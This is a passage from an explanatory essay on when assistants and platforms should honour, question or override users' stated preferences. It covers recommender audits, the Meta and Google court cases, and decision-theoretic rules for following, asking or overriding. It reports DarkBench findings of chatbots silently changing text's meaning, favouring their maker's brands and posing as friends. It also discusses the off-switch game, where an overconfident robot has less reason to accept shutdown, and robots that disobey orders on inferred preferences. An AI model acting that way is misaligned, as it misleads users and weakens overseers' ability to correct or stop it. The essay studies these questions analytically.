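Specific requests were more informative. After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. Going from no such requests to one in every conversation was estimated to reduce the reward by about 6 points, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.56. When Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations, the effect was smaller, about 3.5 points, but still clear. Both figures are rough because the software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found.

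Even so, knowing about the individual barely helped to predict which of two answers they would score higher:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A simple model of what people in general reward | 65.8% |
| Adding the person's comments from other conversations | +0.13 points |
| Adding the person's slider ratings | no detectable gain |
| Adding demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 points |
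| Using a better general model, with no personal information | +1.11 points |

No kind of personal information improved predictions by more than 0.13 percentage points. Although the researchers found lasting differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length, six conversations were too few to measure them. Estimates from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with estimates from the other half. The gain is also averaged over all participants, and the software had found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of them, so a request can matter a great deal to the person who made it and barely change the average.

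The participants were paid to rate older models in short sessions, so someone who has used one assistant for a year may be more predictable. Without that much history, though, an assistant can improve its answers more through better general judgement than through a theory about the user. Scores are also an imperfect measure of what people want, which matters for companies that train models on them. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, and the scores can't show whether they were.

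### A review and a million clicks

People reveal much more when they write about particular things they have tried. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, by Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, compared two ways of recommending products and books, using six large datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. Collaborative filtering, the standard method, learns from interactions such as ratings and purchases, and recommends what people with similar records have chosen. The other method gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a user's past reviews and descriptions of the items, without training it on the datasets.

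Collaborative filtering needed roughly a million interactions, counted across all users, to rank items as well as GPT-5 did. The number ranged from 300,000 to a million on Goodreads and from 800,000 to 10 million on Amazon. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to how much each kind of evidence covers. A three-star rating for a thriller is about one book, while a complaint in a review that the detective solves everything by coincidence is about a feature of many thrillers, including ones that nobody has rated yet. When the researchers had language models turn the reviews into lists of such features and each user's opinion of them, the lists predicted choices as well as the full text did.

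The comparison between text and clicks is imperfect because GPT-5 may already have had a good deal of information about the books, and because a review also reflects behaviour, as the writer has usually chosen the item. The two kinds of evidence also worked best together. An earlier workshop paper, *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026), reached the same conclusion and found that text had its clearest advantage where there was little history to learn from.

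This is compatible with the lottery experiment, in which choices predicted preferences better than statements did, because the tasks differed. The lottery participants had to state their attitude to risk as a general rule, which few people ever do, while reviewers only had to describe what they liked or disliked about something in front of them.

### Which statements deserve the most weight

Statements about a concrete, visible feature of the result, such as "shorter", "in English" or "in kilometres", deserve the most weight. The user can check whether they got what they asked for, and the assistant hardly has to interpret the words. PRISM tested this only for length, but the same reasoning applies to the Tokyo user's language setting, which is far closer to a request for shorter answers than to a slider marked "creativity". The setting is clear, but it is old and may no longer reflect what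 the user wants.

Reactions to something the person has just tried predict what they want almost as well, especially if they include a reason. An assistant told "That was too long, I only needed the date" knows what went wrong and has some idea which other answers would go wrong in the same way. If the person only gives the answer a thumbs-down, the assistant has to guess what was wrong with it.

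Some statements deserve weight because they are attempts to change the behaviour that contradicts them. Suppose a user tells an assistant to stop including celebrity news in a morning summary, then taps on a celebrity story that the assistant includes by mistake. If the user gave the instruction to break a habit, they already expected to tap on such stories, so the tap is no evidence that they have changed their mind. An assistant that treated it as a new instruction would be putting an impulse ahead of the user's considered decision to resist it. Only a new statement, or at least a calmer and more deliberate choice, would show that the instruction no longer applied.

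Broad stated priorities should get the least weight as guides to detail. Participants in PRISM rated factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average and helpful ones at 90, so an assistant learns almost nothing about a user who says they want both. Behaviour is most useful here because it can clarify a vague statement without contradicting it. If someone asks for "clear" explanations and regularly picks the version with a worked example, the assistant can include one next time.

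## Platforms that set aside what users told them

Video and social media platforms let users state their preferences about recommendations through buttons such as "Not interested" and menus for choosing a different feed. The recommender, the software that picks what to show next, weighs these stated preferences against a much larger record of what the user has watched, clicked and skipped. That record can outweigh a stated preference even if no one at the company decided to ignore it. In other cases, the company benefits when a stated preference is overridden, and courts have recently ruled on two of these.

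### How a recommender outweighs a button

A typical recommender predicts how likely a user is to react to an item in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and ranks items by the total. The weights Twitter published in April 2023 included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and −74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see less of an account. People give negative feedback so rarely that its predicted probability is usually tiny, so even this large weight usually subtracts little from a tweet's score. For example, using invented probabilities, a 3% chance of a reply would add 0.405 to the score, while a 0.1% chance of negative feedback would subtract only 0.074. When a user does give negative feedback, it affects the scores of later tweets only if it raises the predicted probability that the user will reject them too.

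Platforms can also end up overriding what users told them because they apply the statements too narrowly or let them expire too soon. Imagine a simpler recommender that keeps a score for each topic, adding 1 for every video the user finishes and subtracting 5 for every "Not interested". Someone who has finished 40 gardening videos has a gardening score of 40 and would have to press the button eight times to bring it to zero. If the platform applies each press only to that video, the score stays at 40 however many videos the user rejects. If presses expire after a month but the viewing record doesn't, the score goes back up to 40. Even if both fade at the same rate, the user adds to the viewing record just by watching videos, but has to make a separate effort to repeat the statement.

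### Tests of the "Not interested" button

The largest test with real users is *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting YouTube recommendations. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups in which the button did different things. Depending on the group, it sent YouTube a "dislike" or a "not interested", blocked the channel, removed a video from the watch history, or, in a control group, sent nothing. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones in each group.

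YouTube's most obvious feedback buttons were the least effective at preventing unwanted recommendations. "Dislike" prevented 12% of them and "not interested" 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Blocking the channel prevented 43%, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. Deleting the record of watching a video was therefore more than twice as effective as stating a dislike for it.

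YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. A spokesperson said they apply to a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. The distinction is fair, since someone who rejects one cooking video may only dislike the cook. But it leaves a user who is tired of cooking videos with no button for saying so.

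Later tests with automated accounts found much larger effects. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), bots watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used a single method to remove it from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. The bots' method probably explains much of the gap between this figure and Mozilla's 11%. The bots existed for less than six hours on average, had one interest, and rejected it persistently. Mozilla's volunteers had ordinary accounts, often with years of viewing history, and pressed the button whenever they chose. The button can evidently work, but real users may seldom press it often enough to outweigh that history.

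Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied TikTok's main feed and also tested whether the effect lasts. They could clone an account by sending TikTok a copy of its viewing record from a new account, which allowed close comparisons. They trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every video on it that appeared among the next 200 in the feed. By then the topic made up 38% to 44.5% of the feed. On accounts that skipped every video, the figure was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the others.

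In a first test on cooking, two clones kept watching, two skipped everything, and two marked cooking videos "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the button. That last share was no longer reliably different from an untrained account's. The clones that used the button had watched each cooking video before marking it, so TikTok gave more weight to the stated preference than to the viewing just before it.

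Kaplan and colleagues then ran five experiments on each topic. After 200 videos of skipping or rejecting, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins continued as before. The researchers counted a relapse if the returning account received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
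| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect lasted better than that of skipping, but in 5 of 15 experiments the bot accounts undid it by watching the topic in full again. Some people who do that have changed their minds, while others have slipped, as the two-selves model would predict. A feed that treats a slip as a new preference badly serves a gambler who is trying to stop. The experiments used bots, so they can't show how often this happens to real people.

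These later audits don't show that YouTube's buttons have improved since 2022, because none of them repeated Mozilla's test on ordinary accounts. But platforms have begun to offer broader controls. In December 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which shows people the topics it has inferred for their short-video feed and lets them ask for more or less of each.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram let people in the European Union choose a feed that doesn't use profiling, meaning it doesn't use personal data to predict their interests. Until January 2026, the profiled feed came back whenever someone closed and reopened the app or moved to another section.

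The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Three of its articles mattered:

- Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems.
- Article 27(3) requires platforms with several options to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, through a control that is direct and easy to reach.
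- Article 25 forbids designs that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

None of them specifies how long a choice must last, so on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court inferred this from their purpose. It reasoned that because choosing the other feed takes a deliberate action, merely moving around the app can't count as a deliberate decision to undo that choice (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Having to choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The court classed the reset as a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users away from the choice they would otherwise make (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*).

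The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persistent and easier to find, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the Dutch parliamentary election that had made the case urgent, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although about 4% of users did not get them until mid-March.

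On appeal, Meta stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the DSA, but said it would challenge it in separate, full proceedings. *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 10 March 2026) therefore deals mostly with urgency and penalties. The court upheld both orders and doubled the cap on penalties to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court also rejected its argument that Instagram's small downward arrow was too obscure a way to reach the other feed. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. For now, the orders protect only users in the Netherlands.

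Bits of Freedom (2025) argues that Meta chose the design because it earns more from a feed where it can show as many ads based on interests and behaviour as possible. This is the claimant's account of Meta's motive, and the orders didn't depend on it. The group also complained that people who chose the other feed lost direct access to features such as private messages, but the appeal court disregarded that complaint because the group had attached no claim to it.

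### Rodriguez v. Google

Google's account settings include a switch called Web & App Activity and a supplementary one for activity on "sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". People who turned the supplementary switch off expected Google to stop saving this activity, but Google continued to collect data from other companies' apps through code it supplies to app developers. Google described this data as anonymized.

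In September 2025, a California jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and for intrusion upon seclusion, a related privacy claim, and awarded $425,651,947. It rejected a third claim, under a computer-access law, and awarded no punitive damages. The class numbered about 98 million people, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*, so the award was about $4.34 per person before the $146.8 million in lawyers' fees.

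Google argued that it had told people they could control what was saved "in your Google Account", which implied that the switch didn't govern data kept elsewhere. It hadn't inferred that these users had changed their minds. After the verdict, a spokesperson said that "when they turn off personalization, we honor that choice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*. But the evidence at trial suggested that Google knew people understood the switch differently. Participants in a survey it had commissioned expected the switch to stop their activity from being saved. One employee wrote that the company's wording gave users a "false sense of security" and called it "very deceptive".

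The plaintiffs asked the judge to make Google stop the collection, delete the data and hand over $2.36 billion in profits. *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief* (2026), issued on 30 January by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, refused all three requests. The judge explained that collecting the data was not illegal in itself, and that the violation was misleading people about it. Google had previously overridden the setting without telling users, but had since added a notice that it can collect data not associated with an account "regardless of these settings". Under the new wording, the judge wrote, "the user has no say".

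Google used the data to show advertisers that their ads had led to downloads or purchases, which encouraged them to buy more ads. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that this brought in $4.14 billion, but the judge found the estimate unsupported, partly because about 80% of advertisers also used outside services to check their ads. After the judge again refused to set aside the verdict, Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

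### Resets, repeated prompts and misleading switches

Meta's feed and Google's switch illustrate two dark patterns that set aside stated preferences, the reset and the misleading switch. A company can get a similar result by asking again until the user gives in. Suppose an app asks once a week whether to turn on personalized recommendations, and the possible answers are "Yes" and "Not now". Someone who doesn't want them has a 5% chance of tapping "Yes" each time, through haste or fatigue. After 20 weeks, the chance that they have tapped "Yes" at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The app stores a "Yes" indefinitely but a "Not now" for only a week, so recorded preferences drift towards "Yes" even if nobody's real preference changes.

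Under Article 25 of the DSA, the European Commission may issue guidelines on practices such as repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. Companies may still nudge people towards choices they might have missed if this doesn't materially distort their decision, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In California, a business must wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out of the sale of their data to opt back in.

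Global Privacy Control lets people opt out of the sale and sharing of their personal data without having to do so on every site. The browser signals the opt-out by adding a header, "Sec-GPC: 1", to each request. California requires businesses to treat this signal as a valid opt-out. If a user's setting on the business's own site permits the sale, the business must still follow the signal, but it may tell the user about the conflict and ask for consent. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it had ignored these signals.

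Like the Accept-Language header, the signal doesn't always reflect a setting the user chose, because browsers such as Brave send it by default. California favours privacy when the user's intent is unclear. This makes sense because a business that wrongly honours the signal loses some revenue until the user consents, while one that wrongly ignores it sells data that the user can't get back.

### Dark patterns in chatbots

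Chatbots can steer people through their replies as well as through menus. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 language models from five companies and had other models check the answers for six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. On average, the tested models showed the behaviour being checked for in 48% of conversations, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

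The category closest to an override is "sneaking", in which a chatbot changes the meaning of a text that the user asked it only to summarize or rephrase. Chatbots did this in 79% of the relevant conversations. Brand bias, where a chatbot favours its own maker's products, is closer to the conflict of interest in the Meta and Google cases. The benchmark also covers chatbots that pose as a friend to keep people talking.

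The researchers wrote the prompts to elicit this behaviour, so the results show that it is easy to provoke, but not how often users encounter it. The results also don't show that a company intended it, since a model that changes the meaning of a paragraph may just be bad at paraphrasing. The models tested are now well out of date.

### The platforms' defence

Platforms can argue that behaviour predicts satisfaction better than feedback buttons do. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues gave this some support for tweets in general, but not for political tweets. Even a prediction that works on average may fail for people who have said something that contradicts it, as the guess based on location did in the Tokyo example. Pressing and holding a TikTok video to find "Not interested" takes more effort than letting the video play, so a user who does it probably means it.

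Another argument is that hardly anyone uses the controls. That is partly because people don't know about them. In a survey of 300 American adults that accompanied the 2023 YouTube audit, 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button, but 82.8% of those who knew about it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. TikTok puts its version of the button in the share menu or behind a long press. Few good figures on use are available outside the companies. In August 2025 the European Commission was still seeking contractors to find out, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

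Resets also distort the companies' own usage data. Someone who repeatedly picks the unprofiled feed, loses it each time and gives up will appear in the logs as having tried it and gone back. An analyst could take this as evidence that people prefer the profiled feed, when the resets caused the behaviour. Meta could get better evidence by comparing Dutch users, whose choice has lasted since January 2026, with users elsewhere. It might well find that few people choose the unprofiled feed, a possibility that Fabbri also raises. That would be a good reason not to make it the default, but it wouldn't justify taking it away from people who chose it.

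The strongest argument for a reset is that choices go out of date. Someone might pick the unprofiled feed during an election, forget about it, and wonder months later why Instagram has become dull. A persistent setting makes this kind of missed revision more likely, but that justifies a reminder after several months, not a reset each time the person opens the app.

### When the inference favours the company

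An event is evidence that someone has changed their mind only if it is more likely to happen when they have than when they haven't. Reopening Instagram isn't such evidence, because people who still want the unprofiled feed reopen the app too. Suppose that 5% of those who chose it yesterday have changed their minds by today, and that everyone opens the app again. Only 5% of those who reopen it have changed their minds, so 95% of the resets are wrong overrides.

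A company with nothing to gain has little reason to act on evidence this weak, so when an override makes the company money, its own interest explains the decision better than anything it has learned about the user. Meta dropped the unprofiled feed when a user reopened the app, but didn't drop the profiled feed for the same reason. If it had only been guarding against outdated choices, it would have let both expire.

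A profitable inference can still be correct, since a streaming service also gains when it recommends a film that someone loves. Some bad overrides also don't benefit the operator. OpenAI, for example, had no obvious reason to send English updates to a user who had set everything to Korean. The operator's gain therefore doesn't prove that an override is wrong, but it should raise the amount of evidence needed. If an assistant earns commission on bookings and a user asks for a hotel under $100, suggesting one at $80 should take little evidence, while concluding that the user would be happier at $160 should take far more.

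## Choosing whether to follow, ask or override

An assistant that doubts a stated preference can follow it, ask the user about it or override it. It can compare these options using decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, by weighing the harm or inconvenience each is likely to cause the user.

### The basic rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the stated preference is not what the user now wants.
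- *b* is the user's loss if the assistant follows the preference in that case, which is a missed revision.
- *c* is the user's loss if the assistant overrides a preference they still hold, which is a wrong override.
- *a* is the cost to the user of being asked.

Following the stated preference causes a loss only if the preference no longer holds, so the expected loss is *pb*. Overriding it causes a loss only if it still holds, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*. Asking causes a loss of *a* either way, assuming for now that the user answers correctly and the assistant acts on the answer. The assistant should choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

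Suppose that the user loses 1 unit by answering a short question, 4 from a missed revision and 10 from a wrong override. (All the losses in these examples are invented.) Following is better than asking when 4*p* is less than 1, so the assistant should follow the preference when *p* is below 0.25. Overriding is better than asking when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, so the assistant should override when *p* is above 0.9. Between 0.25 and 0.9 it should ask. In general, the thresholds are *a*/*b* and 1 − *a*/*c*.

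An assistant working overnight may have nobody to ask. It must then compare 4*p* with 10(1 − *p*), and should override only if *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), or about 0.71. The expected loss from guessing is highest at this threshold, at about 2.9. If the burden of a question on the user were greater than that, asking would never be the best choice.

For the Tokyo user, the earlier calculation put *p* at 30% from the English setting alone and 46% after a month of Japanese searches. Both are in the range where the assistant should ask, or keep using English if it can't. The badly designed system that counted Tokyo twice put *p* at 97%, so it would override. It would calculate an expected loss of about 0.3, when the true expected loss is 5.4.

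The same rule gives different answers in two other examples from earlier:

| Situation | *p* | *b* | *c* | Follow | Ask | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English setting in Tokyo | 0.46 | 4 | 10 | 1.83 | **1** | 5.42 |
| Request for the 6 a.m. train from someone who usually travels later | 0.05 | 10 | 50 | **0.5** | 1 | 47.5 |
| Request to heat the oven to 350 °C for an American recipe | 0.99 | 20 | 5 | 19.8 | 1 | **0.05** |

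The assistant should book the 6 a.m. train without asking for confirmation, because someone who names an unusual time probably means it. It should set the oven to 177 °C and tell the cook.

Uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to ask. An assistant may have no idea whether someone prefers a 12-hour or a 24-hour clock, but if the loss from a wrong guess is only 0.2, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1, a tenth of the loss from asking. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for deciding when AI agents should ask questions, recommends asking only if the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the loss from asking. Here, the expected improvement equals the expected loss from the assistant's best guess, which is the smaller of *pb* and (1 − *p*)*c*.

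### Horvitz and LookOut

The use of two thresholds goes back to at least 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a Microsoft program called LookOut. It read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a classifier first trained on about 1,000 messages. Below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing. Between the two, it asked whether the user wanted to schedule something, and above the higher one, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

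Horvitz assigned a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. If *A* means that the program acts and *G* that the user has the goal in question, then:

Expected utility of acting = *p* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*A*, not *G*)

Expected utility of not acting = *p* · *u*(not *A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(not *A*, not *G*)

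Here *p* is the probability that the user wants the program to act. Each formula gives a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the program should act when *p* is above the value where the lines cross. If the user gains *b* from help they want and loses *c* from help they don't want, that value is *c*/(*b* + *c*), as in the rule above. Asking adds a third line, which is usually above the line for acting if the user doesn't want help and below it if they do. This creates the two thresholds.

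The thresholds depend on the situation. Unwanted help is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. The threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when help doesn't come. LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people spent more time reading them.

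When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it could display the whole week. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is unsure. Similarly, an assistant could keep answering the Tokyo user in English but add the Japanese names of places and forms, which are useful whichever language the user prefers.

### A cost for acting against an explicit choice

LookOut mostly decided whether to help people who had said nothing about what they wanted. Acting against something a person has said can leave them worse off even when the assistant guesses correctly. If an assistant sometimes drops instructions, its users have to check whether it followed them, and may stop giving any. If *k* is this extra loss, the expected loss from overriding becomes (1 − *p*)*c* + *k*. Asking avoids *k*, because the assistant then acts on the user's new answer.

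Since (1 − *p*)*c* can't be negative, the expected loss from overriding is always at least *k*. If *k* is greater than *a*, asking therefore has a lower expected loss than overriding at every value of *p*, even when the assistant is certain. The assistant then only has to choose between following the preference and asking about it. For example, suppose *k* is 1.5 and the assistant is 99% sure that the Tokyo user now wants Japanese. The expected loss is 1.6 for overriding, 3.96 for following and 1 for asking. In the oven example, the assistant should now ask "Celsius or Fahrenheit?" before it changes anything.

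If *k* is smaller than *a*, overrides become rarer but are still sometimes right. When *k* is 0.5, for example, the threshold for overriding the Tokyo user's setting rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If the assistant can't ask, the threshold is (*c* + *k*)/(*b* + *c*), which is 0.82 for the Tokyo user when *k* is 1.5. If *k* is at least as large as *b*, the assistant should never override when it can't ask. The threshold for the oven is only 0.26 when *k* is 1.5, so the assistant should still turn the temperature down if the cook has left the room.

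*k* is the most debatable number in the rule. Someone who cares only about results would count damage to trust where they could measure it and otherwise set *k* to zero. Someone who thinks people are entitled to make their own decisions, including bad ones, would set it high.

The argument for always asking also rests on assumptions that can fail:

- **The answer is reliable.** Suppose the assistant ends up acting on the wrong answer with probability *e*, because the user misreads the question or the assistant misapplies the reply. Asking then costs *a* + *e*(*pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*). In the Tokyo case, following becomes better than asking once *e* is above about 11%. To rule out overriding altogether, *k* has to exceed *a* + *eb*.
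- **The system knows what the user wants instead.** The Tokyo user may have stopped wanting English but now want Korean, in which case switching to Japanese is wrong too.
- **The losses are the user's.** A booking assistant could justify many more overrides by counting its operator's commission instead.
- **The estimate of *p* is accurate.** The rule gives no protection against a confident mistake, as the 97% estimate for the Tokyo user shows.

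### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar calculation to study when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

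A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if *U* is positive, so waiting for the human's decision allows only the good outcomes. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

An override fits this model if following the stated preference takes the place of switching off. Suppose overriding is worth +4 if the user has changed their mind and −10 if they haven't, and the assistant is 95% sure they have. Overriding at once is worth 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3 on average. Waiting for the user's decision is worth 3.8 on average, because the user would block the override when it is wrong.

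The robot in the game defers because consulting the human doesn't reduce its payoff. If asking a question reduces the payoff by 1, waiting is worth only 2.8, and the assistant does better by overriding. An assistant that aims only to serve its user, and is unsure what they want, may therefore override them to save them the trouble of answering. The penalty *k* prevents this when it is larger than the loss from asking.

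The result also weakens if people make mistakes when they decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They model less extreme cases with a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. This human rarely errs when a lot is at stake. If β is 2 in the example above, the user has a 12% chance of refusing a change they want, but only a 0.7% chance of accepting one they don't. With those error rates, an assistant that is more than about 95% sure the user wants the change should override, even if asking would be no inconvenience.

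The same reasoning can lead a badly calibrated system to ignore people who are right. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. But a robot that doubts everything does little that is useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

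### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that, unlike the one in the off-switch game, can't consult the human. In each round, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different one. Each action has features, such as the price and departure time of a train. The human gives each feature a fixed weight, and the value of an action is the weighted sum of its features. The robot doesn't know the weights but can estimate them from the human's orders, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

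Milli and colleagues modeled the human as noisily rational, meaning that the human is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate the human's preference weights, then takes the action that looks best. They proved that the second robot does at least as well on average in every round if it has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of the evidence. The two do equally well only if the second robot also always obeys, which is the right policy only for a human who never makes mistakes.

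A simplified example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose that a traveller chooses between an early and a late train, that the same one is always better for them, and that they pick the better one 80% of the time. A robot that always obeys is right 80% of the time. Now suppose that they order the late train four times and then the early one. If neither train was more likely to be better at the start, the chance that the late train is better is:

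(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.2⁴ × 0.8) ≈ 0.98

The fifth order is almost certainly a mistake, so the robot should book the late train. In effect, it uses the traveller's earlier orders to correct the latest one. With enough orders, a robot like this obeys only when the human has picked the best action. People who make more mistakes eventually have more to gain from it, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

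The calculation fails if the traveller has a morning meeting and the robot's model has no feature for meetings. The model still gives a 98% chance of a mistake, whereas the table above, which allowed for reasons the assistant couldn't see, gave 5%. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed and eventually gained the full advantage. A designer who isn't sure whether something matters to users should therefore include it in the model.

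How the robot estimated preferences also mattered. A robot can start with assumptions about what people usually want, as an assistant does when it expects everyone in Tokyo to prefer Japanese. This gives the best results if the assumptions are right, but the robot may disobey the first order it receives. Milli and colleagues also studied a robot that starts without such assumptions and looks for the weights that make the human's orders most probable. This robot obeys a first order whenever any set of weights could explain it. Its actions also stay the same if its designers misjudge how often the human makes mistakes.

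The robot can check its own model by obeying at first. In the simulations, it obeyed the first ten orders whatever it thought of them, and for each one it tested whether any weights in its model would make that order the best choice. If it often found none, the model was probably missing something the human cared about, and the robot went on obeying. The robot did better with this check than without it when its model was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't.

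The model assumes that people's preferences never change. If a traveller started a job with earlier hours and began ordering early trains, the robot would treat those orders as mistakes and keep booking late trains until it had seen enough early orders. Milli and colleagues concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

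### Overrides that are easy to undo

Some software constantly overrides what people type, with little harm. A phone keyboard changes "teh" to "the" as the user types. Asking about each word would take longer than typing it, and the user can see the change and reverse it. A search engine may respond to "restarant tokyo" with results for "restaurant tokyo" and a link to the original spelling above them. When the correction is less certain, it can search for the words as typed and offer the correction under "Did you mean".

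Both designs let the user correct a mistake with about one click. Suppose a click is a loss of 0.5. If only the override is easy to undo, *c* falls from 10 to 0.5 while *b* stays at 4, and the threshold for overriding falls from 71% to 11%. Asking is no longer worthwhile, because it involves a greater loss than a wrong override. But if following the statement is equally easy to correct, *b* is also 0.5 and the threshold is 50%, so the search engine should show the more likely version first. The Tokyo user's assistant could answer in English and add a line offering Japanese. With *p* at 46%, the expected loss is about 0.23, much less than the loss from asking.

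This only works if people notice the change. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as planning an overnight trip. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as a hotel budget. The requirements stayed on screen beside the answer. Participants whose assistant asked no questions later said they had noticed the specific problem in only 50% of the faulty answers, and they accepted 39% of the faulty answers unchanged.

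The faults in that experiment resemble silent overrides. If half of users notice a wrong override and undo it, losing only 0.5, while the other half lose the full 10, the average loss is 5.25 and the threshold for overriding rises from 11% to 57%. An undo button therefore helps much less if the assistant doesn't say what it changed, and it doesn't help at all once the assistant has sent an email or bought a nonrefundable ticket.

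Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant, REVOIR, that takes later corrections into account. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists several things that the user might mean and judges how well each fits the conversation.
2. REVOIR simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how good its action would then be. If users can correct its actions, it also simulates acting at once and receiving a correction.
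3. It subtracts the cost of the messages, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

In a test on ambiguous questions, when simulated users could correct an answer they didn't want, REVOIR asked fewer questions. Its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method in the comparison. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

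These simulated users generally corrected any answer that missed what they meant, but the real people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues overlooked many faults. An assistant that expects corrections users never make will ask too few questions. Ordinary reasoning models also asked very few questions when the researchers let them reason for longer.

### What a question costs

How much a question burdens the user depends partly on when the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research by Adamczyk and Bailey, who showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. Asking which language to use is a small burden when someone opens the settings menu and a larger one when they are rushing to catch a train.

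People don't necessarily dislike being asked. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied than the others and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they also checked its answers less:

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
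| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
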